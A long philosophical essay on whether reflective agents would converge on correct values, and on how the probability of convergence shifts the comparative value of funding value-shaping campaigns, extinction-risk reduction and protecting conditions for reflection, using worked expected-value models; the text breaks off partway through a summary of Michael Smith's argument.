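# Would Future People Converge on Good Values? What the Answer Means for Shaping Values Now

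## What it means for values to converge under reflection

Moral convergence is the idea that people who start with different values would come to share the same ones if they had enough time, information and ability to think them through. Philosophers have mostly debated it as evidence about whether morality is objective. It also matters to people who want to benefit the far future, because whether it would happen affects what is worth funding today.

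Suppose two donors each have ten million dollars and want people living thousands of years from now to have the best possible lives. One expects later generations to work out what is good. She funds defences against engineered pandemics so that humanity survives long enough to do this, and leaves decisions about what to build to people who will know more than she does. The other expects later generations to keep the values they inherit. He thinks a civilisation that survived with poor values would act on them for as long as it lasted, so he funds campaigns to widen moral concern to animals, or invests the money so that a larger sum can spread good values later. The donors could agree on every fact about pandemics and campaigns and still fund different things, because they disagree about how people's values will change over a very long time.

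*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned, undated draft with the warning "Very early thoughts", draws much the same contrast. It concludes that if the probability of convergence is around one half, the best course is to bring civilisation to a good enough state and let future people take over. If the probability is one in a billion, improving how the future goes, given survival, looks much more attractive. Calculating how the balance shifts between those two figures requires clearly defined terms.

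### Reflection, idealised values and persistence

Reflection means revising one's values through better information, argument, experience and time. Someone who stops eating pigs after reading about their behaviour has reflected, and so has someone who comes home from a year abroad less sure of her country's customs. A person's idealised values are those they would hold after reflecting much further than is possible now.

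In a comment on Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), the researcher Lukas Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment, meaning the options open to the person, and a strategy, meaning how she uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser versed in the various schools of philosophy. The person can set up simulated copies of herself who grew up in another family, or who read the same philosophers in a different order, and study what they write about their conclusions. Eventually she gives the adviser a precise specification of values, which are then her idealised values. Some people would use a conservative strategy and guard certain convictions against revision from the start. Others would be open-minded and learn as much as they could before forming any convictions.

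Reflection may not lead a person to one definite set of values. Gloor thinks reaching one's idealised values is somewhere between discovering them and creating them. Where a person ends up may depend on the order in which she meets the arguments, the adviser's choice of words, or the company she keeps while reflecting. If small changes like these lead to very different endpoints, her idealised values are under-defined. It is then unclear what it would mean for her values to converge with a stranger's, since she might reach different values herself if she reflected a second time.

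People can disagree about what to do without disagreeing about values. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences from it. Better evidence could settle that dispute without changing either person's values. The hard cases for anyone who expects convergence are moral disagreements that would persist among people who are at least rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, reserves the term "fundamental" for these disagreements.

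Persistence is how long a change made now continues to make a difference. The donor who funds campaigns needs their effects to last a long time. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can substantially influence the long-term future by affecting how values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. Convergence reduces persistence. If people would reach the same values from any starting point, a campaign that shifts opinion today may lead them to agree sooner, but it does not change what they finally agree on.

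### Agreement, correct agreement and agreement that moves people

"Convergence" can refer to three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that people come to agree. A stronger claim is that they come to agree on the correct values, and the strongest is that this agreement also motivates them to act.

People can agree on values and still be wrong. Forethought's essay points out that if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. We can extend the example by imagining that every country eventually adopted the victor's outlook and taught it to children who never met an alternative. Surveys would then find strong moral agreement that resulted entirely from who won the war.

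People can also agree on the correct moral view and not act on it. Suppose that people who live comfortably have a duty to give part of their income to charity, and that everyone comes to believe this. Many people already believe it and still don't give. A whole society could likewise share an accurate view of what would make the future good but have little desire to bring it about.

Forethought calls the strongest claim WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational. It holds if most people with power would learn what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it, provided that no major obstacle, such as extinction or an early lock-in, prevents this. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that WAM-convergence would lead to a mostly-great future, one that captures most of the value a future could feasibly have. They note that if reflection reliably had this effect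 on whoever holds power, even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of turning out well, because the dictator too would work out what is valuable and come to want it. They report that a surprising number of people who read early drafts of the essay believed this.

A weaker possibility is partial convergence, where people who hold only a minority of power reach the correct values and act on them. How much good they could do depends on whether they can strike bargains with everyone else (moral trade).

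### Wanting the good as such

"Motivated to pursue the good" is ambiguous, and Forethought's essay uses a character called Alice to separate the two readings. Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. Suppose she learns that something else would be better. If she would carry on as before, she simply wanted to help the poor, and her belief that this was best didn't motivate her. If she would change course, at least part of what she wanted was to do whatever is best. Philosophers call this second motivation wanting the good "de dicto", or wanting the good as such. It also gives Alice a reason to find out what is best, which she would lack if she simply wanted to help the poor.

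*Better Futures*, the Forethought series that includes the essay, gives a more everyday comparison. Bob says he wants to speak to the manager. He may mean his friend, who happens to be the manager, so a different manager would be no use to him. Or he may want to complain to whoever the manager is, in which case he might start by asking who that is.

WAM-convergence requires people to want the good as such. This is contentious, because many philosophers find the motive faintly unpleasant. A man who visits his sick friend because visiting is the best available act, rather than for the friend's sake, seems to care about the wrong thing, and critics have called this attitude "fetishistic". MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the objection but reply that a great future may be a narrow target, which people would hit only by coincidence if nobody aimed at it. The man can still love his friend on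 this view, because it requires only that some people care about getting the answer right when they decide what to do with very large resources. They don't need to care at the outset. If a strong form of moral realism is true, people might come to want to do what is best as they reflect.

### Correct by what standard?

The discussion so far leaves open what makes values "correct." Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is true, people whose values have converged may have found the moral truth or may all have made the same mistake.

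Subjectivism is the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person judging. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. More sophisticated versions define your correct values by the preferences you would have after some idealising process. On these versions, two people converge accurately when their separate processes of reflection lead to the same values.

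Subjectivists disagree about whether to expect convergence. According to notes at the start of *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Michael Smith held in *The Moral Problem* that the truth of claims about what people have reason to do depends on convergence among fully rational creatures, and he had some confidence that it would occur. David Sobel, in *From Valuing to Value*, thinks convergence is unlikely but is still an idealising subjectivist. He can accept that what is good for one person to pursue may differ from what is good for another, however long both reflect.

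Philosophers also disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate by their nature. Internalists hold that they do, so if you believe that stealing is wrong, you are, other things being equal, more averse to stealing than you would otherwise be. On that view, people who agreed on the correct morality would have some motivation to act on it, though people might avoid learning what is right to protect themselves from that motivation. Forethought suggests that something like this may explain why people dislike being lectured on their duty to give to charity.

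Externalists deny that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation. On their view, someone can sincerely conclude that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If externalists are right, a society could settle every moral question correctly and still need some further source of motivation to act on the answers.

Realism and convergence are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. The confusion arises partly because many philosophers have argued, as Hassan reports, that realism is false if fundamental moral disagreements exist. There might be moral truths that most minds never find or never care about. Humans might also converge because they share an evolved psychology, without any independent moral truth leading them to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that readers who find realism confused ask instead which beings, from which starting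 points, would end up with the same values, and whether they would endorse those values themselves.

### How far convergence might reach

Their essay sets out three scenarios. Each assumes good conditions, and in each the convergence at issue is accurate and motivational.

- *Almost no convergence.* Beings with different preferences stay apart after reflection, whatever kind of beings they are. Two neighbours who vote the same way today might, after a thousand years of thought, want quite different things done with a galaxy.
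- *Convergence among humans only.* Humans generally converge with one another, while aliens and AI systems generally do not converge with humans. One can draw the circle more tightly, around people of one nation, one religion or one moral outlook, or around "people sufficiently similar to me". The general name for this family is like-minded convergence.
- *Broad convergence.* At least a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge with each other, despite very different origins.

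Like-minded convergence needs a shared starting point rich enough that separate processes of reflection lead to the same result. Broad convergence cannot rely on that, since humans and aliens may have little in common, so something about the world itself must lead them to the same view. The arguments for the correct view may be much stronger than those for its rivals, or having a good experience may incline anyone to believe that it is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the humans-only scenario is commonly believed but less plausible than either of the others, a judgement that rests on contested philosophical arguments.

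For a donor who trusts later generations, how widely values would converge matters as much as whether they would converge at all. According to *Should we expect moral convergence?*, there is some significant chance that higher intelligence would evolve again within the next billion years of habitable life if humanity died out and other mammals survived. If convergence extends across species, those successors might do as well as humans would have done. If it is limited to humans, a different intelligent species would reach values of its own, and the donor would have much stronger reasons to protect humanity in particular.

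### Where values might go instead

The draft also names several ways a civilisation could miss the correct values, and gives most of them a weak and a strong version. The weak versions concern civilisations in general, while the strong versions concern only "sufficiently good" civilisations, which avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and AI dictatorship over the next thousand years. The strong versions are more troubling because none of these catastrophes can explain the failure.

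Path-dependence means that the values a civilisation ends up with depend significantly on the conditions of its early development. In the draft, values count as depending on early conditions only if those conditions allow some prediction of the outcome. If early values determined later ones so chaotically that nobody could foresee the result, that would not count. The donor who funds campaigns is betting on path-dependence in this sense, since he has to know in which direction his money will shift later values.

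If moral reflection is a random walk, the final values are basically random. Forethought illustrates how this could be true even though people today agree on a good deal. Two walkers who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be near each other, but that is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may agree now only because they are all still close to the start.

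A footnote in Forethought's series models this mathematically, with each person's values as a point on a plane and reflection moving the points by independent Brownian motion, a continuous random movement. If all the points start at a common origin and each coordinate has variance *t* after time *t*, the expected distance of a view from the origin is √(π*t*/2). The expected distance between two views is √(π*t*), which is larger by a factor of √2. Four times as much reflection therefore leaves people, on average, twice as far apart. A campaign that shifted everyone's starting point by a fixed amount would still shift the average endpoint by that amount, but the spread around the average would keep growing until the shift was small by comparison.

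The result depends on the assumption that nothing pulls the walkers in any direction. If a force pulls them all towards the same point, more strongly the further they stray from it, their views stop spreading apart, and the typical gap between them settles at a fixed size, which is small if the pull is strong. The model is therefore no evidence against broad convergence, because people who expect broad convergence believe that reflection exerts such a pull.

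Random final values would frustrate both donors, but how badly depends on their ethics. If random values are as likely to produce a great good as an equally great evil, the two cancel out, and the draft advises ignoring the possibility of random values when deciding what to do. But many moral views hold that there are more ways for the world to be bad than good, or that bad things count for more. On those views, a random outcome is something to fear.

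Civilisations might also converge on the wrong values. Under what the draft calls power convergence, they end up with preferences and beliefs that help them gain economic power, technological power or population, and that are roughly unrelated to what the correct values would recommend. Later generations would agree, as the donor who trusted them expected, but the donor would have been wrong to rely on that agreement. The campaigner would do no better if the values he taught gave way to ones that made their holders richer or more numerous.

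Assadi (2025), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, describes a related possibility, an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture, which he attributes to competitive pressure rather than choice. An evolutionary future doesn't require anyone's values to change. Even if nearly everyone shared a moral view and wanted to act on it, competition could still keep them from getting the world they all preferred.

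## Models of how expected convergence changes the value of shaping values now

How much convergence matters to the two donors depends on how good the future would be without it. If almost any free and prosperous society would be nearly as good as the best one possible, the donor who funds pandemic defences can stop worrying about what later generations will value. But if most futures that look good to us would achieve only a small part of their potential, she needs some reason to expect later generations to do better.

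### How much a good future could still lack

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for the more pessimistic possibility in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They score futures by comparing them with gambles. Extinction scores 0, and a best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. A mostly-great future is one that scores more than 0.5.

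They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace on a restored Earth and are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. This society could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants never notice. They might own digital minds as we own software, even though those minds have interests. They might pursue the wrong things because they are mistaken about whether knowledge and friendship matter or only bliss does. Or there might be too few of them, since a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system.

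A toy model in the essay shows how one flaw could greatly reduce a future's value. Suppose that value is the product of five factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures reach 0.24, half the 99.9th-percentile score.

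This pessimism depends on the factors being independent. A civilisation careful enough to treat digital minds well might also think carefully about population and space, and so score high on all three. Accurate convergence is the extreme case, since people who knew what makes a future good and wanted it would get every factor right for the same reason.

How narrow the target is also depends on the correct moral view. If value is linear, so that twice the resources achieve twice as much, one perfect galaxy achieves about a twenty-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the target is usually no wider if there is a limit to how good things can get. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small by comparison that value is practically linear in what humanity adds. If the limit applies only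 to what humanity adds, and we total goods and bads separately, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could miss the target by devoting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad ends.

The target is wide if we subtract bads from goods first and then apply the limit. But then adding one happy solar system to millions of galaxies of evenly balanced good and evil could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. They also admit that their own conclusion is unintuitive, because it implies that a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

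Someone unwilling to take that gamble may prefer to aim for steady improvement towards a good but imperfect society. The scoring does not count against steady improvement, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. The difficulty arises when someone must choose between caution and ambition. The essay compares a cautious option, which has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a near-best future, with an ambitious option, which has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

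Someone unsure whether value has a limit needs a common scale to compare the different views, and the choice of scale can determine whether she should prefer the cautious option or the ambitious one. If she assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally large on every view, the cautious option is much better. If she gives every view the same variance across possible outcomes, the cautious option is only slightly better. If she matches the views in pairs, using the cases on which each pair agrees, the ambitious option is better. So one can accept that the target is narrow and still think that steady improvement is the better aim.

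### Persuasion against survival

Brian Tomasik compared the two donors' strategies in a 2013 essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. His character Bob wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this pointless or horrifying. Of the *N* people competing to shape the future, only *U* share Bob's goal. The chance that humans survive and colonise space is *P*.

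Bob values a future full of utilitronium at 1 and any other future at roughly 0. If each competitor has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, or controls an equal share of the resources, a surviving future is worth *U*/*N* to him on average. The expected value of the future to him is therefore *P* × *U*/*N*.

Bob can work on survival and raise *P* by a proportion *X*, which gains him *X* × *P* × *U*/*N*. Or he can persuade people and raise *U* by a proportion *Y*, which gains him *Y* × *P* × *U*/*N*. These gains differ only in *X* and *Y*, so he should choose the work with the larger percentage increase. Tomasik thinks an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve an *X* of 0.1%, because extinction is hard to prevent and almost everyone already wants to prevent it. The same money could plausibly increase the number of supporters of a rare view by 1%,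 5% or 10%. The advantage shrinks as a view spreads. If 50 million people already supported utilitronium, winning another 50,000 would increase support by only 0.1%.

Tomasik then corrects the assumption that other futures are worthless to Bob. If each has a small value *E*, survival work gains about *X* × *P* × (*U*/*N* + *E*) when supporters are few. Dividing by the gain from persuasion gives

(*X*/*Y*) × (1 + *E* ÷ (*U*/*N*)).

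Tomasik tries *U*/*N* = 10⁻⁵ (5,000 supporters among 500 million people) and *E* = 10⁻⁴. The ratio becomes 11*X*/*Y*, so survival work is better only if *X* is more than an eleventh of *Y*. He suggests that with so few supporters *X*/*Y* might be a thousandth or lower, which would still make persuasion far better.

The model assumes that Bob's share of the future depends on how many supporters he has, and that reflection never brings anyone else to his view. We can add a chance *c* that everyone who survives converges on his view. Survival work, ignoring *E*, then gains *X* × *P* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *U*/*N*), while persuasion gains *Y* × *P* × (1 − *c*) × *U*/*N*. With Tomasik's 5,000 supporters and a *c* of just 1%, the value of survival work relative to persuasion rises about a thousandfold. If *X*/*Y* is a thousandth, the two kinds of work are then about equally valuable. Someone with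 a very rare view therefore has to be very sure that others won't converge on it before he gives up survival work to promote it.

Tomasik first considers the objection that people will discover the right values as they become more intelligent and rational. He replies that organisms have to become intelligent and strategic to survive, because they all face the same world, but no comparable pressure pushes them towards the things he cares about. He compares values to the wind and points to changing tastes in fashion, art and theology.

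This reply counts against convergence, but it also weakens the case for the campaign, because if values change like fashions, Bob's converts may change their minds too. Tomasik concedes that his values will very likely be lost, but sees some chance that a single world power will arise within a few centuries and fix its goals permanently. The case for persuasion therefore depends on this kind of lock-in. After reading the researcher Paul Christiano's case against moral advocacy, Tomasik later withdrew his support for the essay insofar as it encourages groups to compete when they could compromise.

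### A worked example

This illustrative model includes convergence and persistence explicitly. Let *S* be the chance that humanity survives, and *c* the chance that survivors converge accurately and act on their values. If humanity survives, the future is worth 1 with convergence and *v* without it. The expected value of the future is then *S* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *v*).

Values work raises *v* by an amount *d*, and only a fraction *p* of that improvement persists. It makes no difference if people would have converged anyway. It gains

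*S* × (1 − *c*) × *p* × *d*.

Survival work raises *S* by a small amount *s*, and what it gains depends on how good surviving futures are on average:

*s* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *v*).

Suppose *S* is 0.8, *v* is 0.05 and *p* is 0.1, and that the same budget could buy either a *d* of 0.001 or an *s* of 0.0001. If *c* is 0.5, values work adds 0.00004 and survival work adds 0.0000525, so values work is worth about 0.76 times as much. If *c* is 0.05, values work adds 0.000076 and survival work adds 0.00000975, so values work is worth about 7.8 times as much. The two are worth the same when *c* is about 0.43.

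Lowering *c* further has little effect. Values work is worth about 13 times as much as survival work at a *c* of 1%, and 16 times as much at zero, because a surviving future still has the value *v*. *Should we expect moral convergence?* gets a far more extreme result because it considers only the best outcome. If convergence has a one-in-a-billion chance, reducing extinction risk by a percentage point raises the chance of the best outcome by 10⁻¹¹. That is a good reason to neglect survival only if all other futures are nearly worthless, rather than worth 5% of the best.

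The draft also considers the argument that philosophy is too difficult for anyone to put the chance of convergence below 1%, and that for most people 1% is enough to justify working on extinction risk. Its author distrusts a probability that is high only because a lower one would seem overconfident, and prefers to invest in both kinds of work. In the worked example, 1% isn't enough, because the campaigner can improve the whole future by a thousandth of the best feasible value. A 1% chance was enough to make Bob's options equally good because persuading a few thousand people gained him so little in absolute terms.

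That is a generous assumption. If *d* is ten times smaller, values work is worth only 0.78 times as much as survival work, even when *c* is 0.05. Reducing *p* to 0.01 has the same effect. The result also depends on the target being narrow. If common-sense utopia is easy to reach and worth 0.8, then *v* is 0.8, and survival work is worth slightly more than values work at the same *c*.

Other intelligent species could change the result in the opposite direction. In Forethought's series, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation after human extinction at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. If no species rebuilt it, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are one half, nobody replaces us in a quarter of cases. Survival work is then worth about 75% less, assuming the replacements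 would do as well as we would. At a *c* of 0.5, this makes values work worth about three times as much as survival work, instead of 0.76 times.

The size of this discount depends on how widely values would converge. If only humans would converge on good values, whatever replaced them would probably do worse, so work on human survival would keep more of its value.

### Protecting the conditions for convergence

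People converge only if they get the chance. We can write *c* as *g* × *k*, where *g* is the chance that a surviving civilisation reaches reasonably good conditions for reflection and for acting on its conclusions, and *k* is the chance of accurate convergence if it does. A third donor might spend her money on raising *g*. If she raises it by *h*, she gains

*S* × *h* × *k* × (1 − *v*),

assuming that a future without convergence is worth *v* however good the conditions were.

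The table uses the other inputs from the worked example and sets *h* at 0.0001. It shows the gain from each kind of work in hundred-thousandths of the value of a best feasible future.

| | *c* = 0.5 (*g* = 0.625, *k* = 0.8) | *c* = 0.05 (*g* = 0.5, *k* = 0.1) | *c* = 0.05 (*g* = 0.1, *k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values work | 4.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Survival work | 5.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Protecting conditions | 6.1 | 0.76 | 3.8 |

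Two people who both put the chance of convergence at 5% can have different priorities. One may think people would probably disagree even after ideal reflection, with only a 10% chance of converging. The other may think ideal reflection would give them a 50% chance of converging, but that they will probably never get to reflect that way. Protecting good conditions for reflection is worth five times as much on the second person's view.

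Forethought's essay on convergence lists several obstacles to reaching those conditions besides extinction. Competition might produce an evolutionary future that nobody chose. False beliefs about non-moral facts might spread because they are catchier than true ones, and some might discourage people who hold them from reconsidering. Early lock-in would leave the people who make the most important decisions unable to bring about a mostly-great future even if they tried.

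MacAskill describes how lock-in could happen after AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A dominant country could train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The country could give the AGI control of the police and the army, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept the same goal. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values last, but a dictator who could run as software might live indefinitely and fill every government post with copies of himself.

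MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, effects on values won't simply wash out over time, contrary to a common objection to this kind of work. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond existential risk* supports the same conclusion, which is a reason to use a higher *p* in the worked example.

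Lock-in raises *p* and lowers *g*, so we shouldn't choose the two numbers separately. If lock-in is close, *p* might be 0.5 and *c* only 0.01, which makes values work worth about 67 times as much as survival work. If lock-in never comes, *p* might be 0.01 and *c* 0.3, which makes values work worth about a sixth as much as survival work. Someone who expects lock-in soon also has to decide whether to delay it or to influence which values it preserves. Delay looks better if *k* is high. If *k* is low, more time for reflection probably wouldn't lead people to the correct values, and influencing which values are preserved might do more good.

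MacAskill favours aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can guide itself to a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would plausibly combine very low existential risk with many flourishing moral outlooks and careful, reflective decisions about the future. His suggestions for keeping options open include preventing autocracy after AGI and making commitments explicitly temporary, neither of which requires the donor to know which values are correct.

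### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell use a simpler model in a supplement to Forethought's series. They approximate the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S* (Surviving) is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *F* (Flourishing) is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a fraction of the best feasible future. In the worked example, *F* is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *v*, which comes to 0.525 when *c* is 0.5 and about 0.1 when *c* is 0.05.

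Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Raising *F* to 100% would give an 80% chance of gaining the missing 90%, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as much. With *S* at 95% and *F* at 5% the ratio is 361, and with *S* at 65% and *F* at 50% it is only about 1.9. Someone who strongly believes in convergence would use a higher *F*, which would remove most of the difference.

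These ratios compare whole problems, but a donor can solve only a small part of either, so MacAskill and Trammell also consider how neglected and how tractable each problem is. People already want to survive. Judging by the figure of about $10 million per life that the US government uses when valuing safety, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. Very few people care how a civilisation would use distant galaxies, so that problem is more neglected, but the lack of interest also makes progress harder. Many of the useful measures would also need international regulation, whereas a single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a catastrophe.

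Their rough guesses are that Flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than Surviving, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying the middle figures would favour Flourishing by about a hundred to one. They conclude only that its priority is at least comparable to that of Surviving, and say that if their case fails, it is probably because of tractability. The case for Flourishing also doesn't apply directly to the donor who funds moral campaigns, because *F* could rise through better institutions or bargains without any change in people's values.

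They also argue that averting a catastrophe may be evidence that *F* is lower than we thought. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. Expected *F* is then 10%. If we learn that our work averted a catastrophe, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to 95% and expected *F* falls to 1.9%, so survival work is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

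Someone who expects strong convergence can reject the assumption that a badly run world stays at 1%. If its people would eventually work out what is good and pursue it, a poor start does less damage. The argument then holds only if bad government now makes later convergence less likely, for instance by causing early lock-in.

MacAskill's estimate of *F* has changed. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. According to Forethought's essay, he moved closer to 10% after considering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then down to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. If accurate convergence leads to a future worth 1, an *F* of 10% means *c* is at most 10%, or only about 5% if other surviving futures are worth 0.05. His estimate also accounts for the possibility that a minority with the correct values could trade with everyone else, which lowers the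 maximum *c*.

### Acting as if convergence were broad

A person who shares this pessimism might conclude that he should seek as much power as possible, since nobody else's reflection would lead them to his values. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that he should act mostly as if convergence is broad, because more is at stake if it is.

They start with a world of almost no convergence, in which you hold a billionth of all power. The future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. This fraction is larger than your share of power because you might influence a major decision or trade with others. Suppose a lifetime of successful striving makes you a hundred times more powerful, and the future's value rises to a millionth. If convergence is instead broad, with Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, they think you could raise Surviving by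 more than a hundred-thousandth or Flourishing by more than a millionth.

The figures are roughly right if we read them as absolute changes. Seeking power gains 10⁻⁶ minus 10⁻⁸, or just under a millionth. Raising Surviving by a hundred-thousandth gains 10⁻⁵ × 0.1, or a millionth. Raising Flourishing by a millionth gains only 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the threshold for Flourishing should be about 1.25 millionths. That discrepancy disappears if we allow for a 20% chance that the power-seeker's future never arrives.

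The comparison leaves out the probability of each scenario. Suppose you could raise Surviving by one part in ten thousand. If convergence is broad, you gain 10⁻⁵, ten times what the power-seeker gains if there is almost no convergence. Assuming broad convergence is then the better bet as long as it is more than a tenth as likely as almost no convergence, but it would be a terrible bet if the chance of broad convergence were one in a billion.

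The comparison also assumes that the best future is equally valuable in both scenarios. MacAskill thinks he would care more about the scenario with broad convergence, because he expects his reflective values would then be more likely to give great weight to what happens on a cosmic scale. He and Moorhouse call this reason much more debatable. The unsigned draft discusses a related argument that things only really matter if a strong form of moral realism is true, or matter thousands or millions of times more if it is. Its author has real sympathy for this argument but expects few others to accept it. Anyone who accepts it would still have to show that realism makes broad convergence likely.

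Persuasion is an alternative to both power-seeking and relying on broad convergence, and its value differs across the three scenarios. Under broad convergence, the people a campaigner converts would have reached the same values without him. With almost no convergence, people who agree with him today would drift away from his values as they reflected, unless something locked in their present views. His work is most valuable if convergence occurs only within groups that people can join, such as a religion or a moral tradition. Recruiting someone would then change the values she would reach on reflection, and she would still agree with him after reflecting.

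### Trusting our own values when others would not share them

Low convergence may also undermine confidence in the values a campaigner wants to spread. One reader of the unsigned draft objected that if most civilisations would fail to reach the correct values, we probably haven't reached them either, and so can't tell what it would mean for the future to go well. The same reader suggested that we could respond by allowing for moral uncertainty and trying to make the future go well in expectation.

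The reply is valid within limits, but it can make values work much less attractive. In the worked example, *d* was the improvement from a successful campaign. Suppose instead that the campaign has a 60% chance of raising *v* by 0.001 and a 40% chance of lowering it by the same amount. The expected improvement is then only a fifth as large, so at a *c* of 0.05, values work falls from 7.8 times the value of survival work to about 1.6 times. If the campaigner is only 55% sure that his values are an improvement, the figure falls to 0.78 times.

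How much people who campaign for their values should doubt them depends partly on what makes values correct. If there is a moral truth that most civilisations miss, a campaigner needs grounds for thinking his own reasoning is more reliable than theirs. A subjectivist has a milder problem, because other people's disagreement doesn't show that she is mistaken. But she has reflected very little compared with her idealised self. If further reflection could lead her to almost any values, campaigning for what she wants today could work against what she would eventually want.

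This doubt applies less to some campaigns. A campaigner who is fairly sure that needless suffering is bad, but has no idea what an ideal society would look like, could campaign only against needless suffering. He could also use arguments and thought experiments to help people reason about what they care about, without pressing them towards his own conclusions. Tomasik still endorsed this kind of work after he turned against purely self-promotional advocacy. It could do good even if the campaigner is wrong about ethics, as long as better reasoning tends to improve people's values.

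## Philosophical arguments about convergence among all reflective agents

Broad convergence is very unlikely to happen by chance. *Should we expect moral convergence?* includes the guess that extremely good ways of organising matter make up far less than one in 100! of all possible ways (100! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100). If that were our base rate, we would need extraordinary evidence to expect a near-best future.

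Yet evidence often overcomes base rates this low. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, but we can become almost certain of the order by turning the cards over. Forethought makes a similar point about flight. Almost no possible genome codes for working wings, but wings evolved more than once because natural selection favoured them. So reflective agents could converge on a tiny target if something steered them towards it, and philosophers who expect broad convergence have proposed several things that might.

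### Removing mistakes

The most modest proposal is that people disagree about morality mainly because they make mistakes.

1. Most moral disagreement rests on false factual beliefs, or on errors in reasoning from principles that both sides share.
2. Better-informed and more intelligent thinkers will make fewer of these mistakes.
3. So they will disagree much less, and eventually hardly at all.

The second premise is plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse call some errors "transparent", meaning that people who make them recognise them once somebody points them out. AI advisers should be good at doing that. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulations of what she would think after millions of years of reflection, each from a different starting point.

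In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human cortex is unsuited to it. He compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, the long-running disagreement in ethics is weak evidence about what better minds would conclude. The moral agreement we have reached so far would also be weak evidence, so his speculation doesn't support optimism about convergence either.

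The first premise is much more doubtful. Philosophers are trained to find errors in reasoning, and they still disagree about how we should live. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, argues that convergence would be a defect in philosophy, rejecting the common view that disagreement shows a failure to progress. If she is right, philosophers may disagree without reasoning badly, and we have less reason to think that better reasoning would bring them together.

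Even a small disagreement that survives reflection could matter a great deal. Two utilitarians might agree on every fact but disagree about when adding a life makes the world better. One thinks any life with positive welfare does, while the other thinks its welfare must exceed some critical level. If, as the unsigned draft supposes, it takes slightly more resources to join experiences together into lasting persons, the first utilitarian would instead fill the universe with momentary subjects, each slightly happy. The second would regard the result as astronomically bad, because each subject falls below the critical level. Neither has made an obvious error. Correcting people's mistakes might therefore settle most of today's policy disputes but still leave them far apart on how to use a galaxy's resources.

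### Shared desires among rational agents

Michael Smith argued more ambitiously in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that reason itself would give every fully rational agent the same basic desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he restated the argument and explained why he now thinks it failed. In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Something is desirable if we would want it for its own sake once our desires were immune to reasoned criticism.
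2. Desires are immune only if they are not arbitrary.
3. Desires are not arbitrary only if every possible agent with desires immune to criticism would share them.
4. As reasoners improve, they come to agree about what is desirable, and a coherent agent's desires change with her beliefs about what is desirable.
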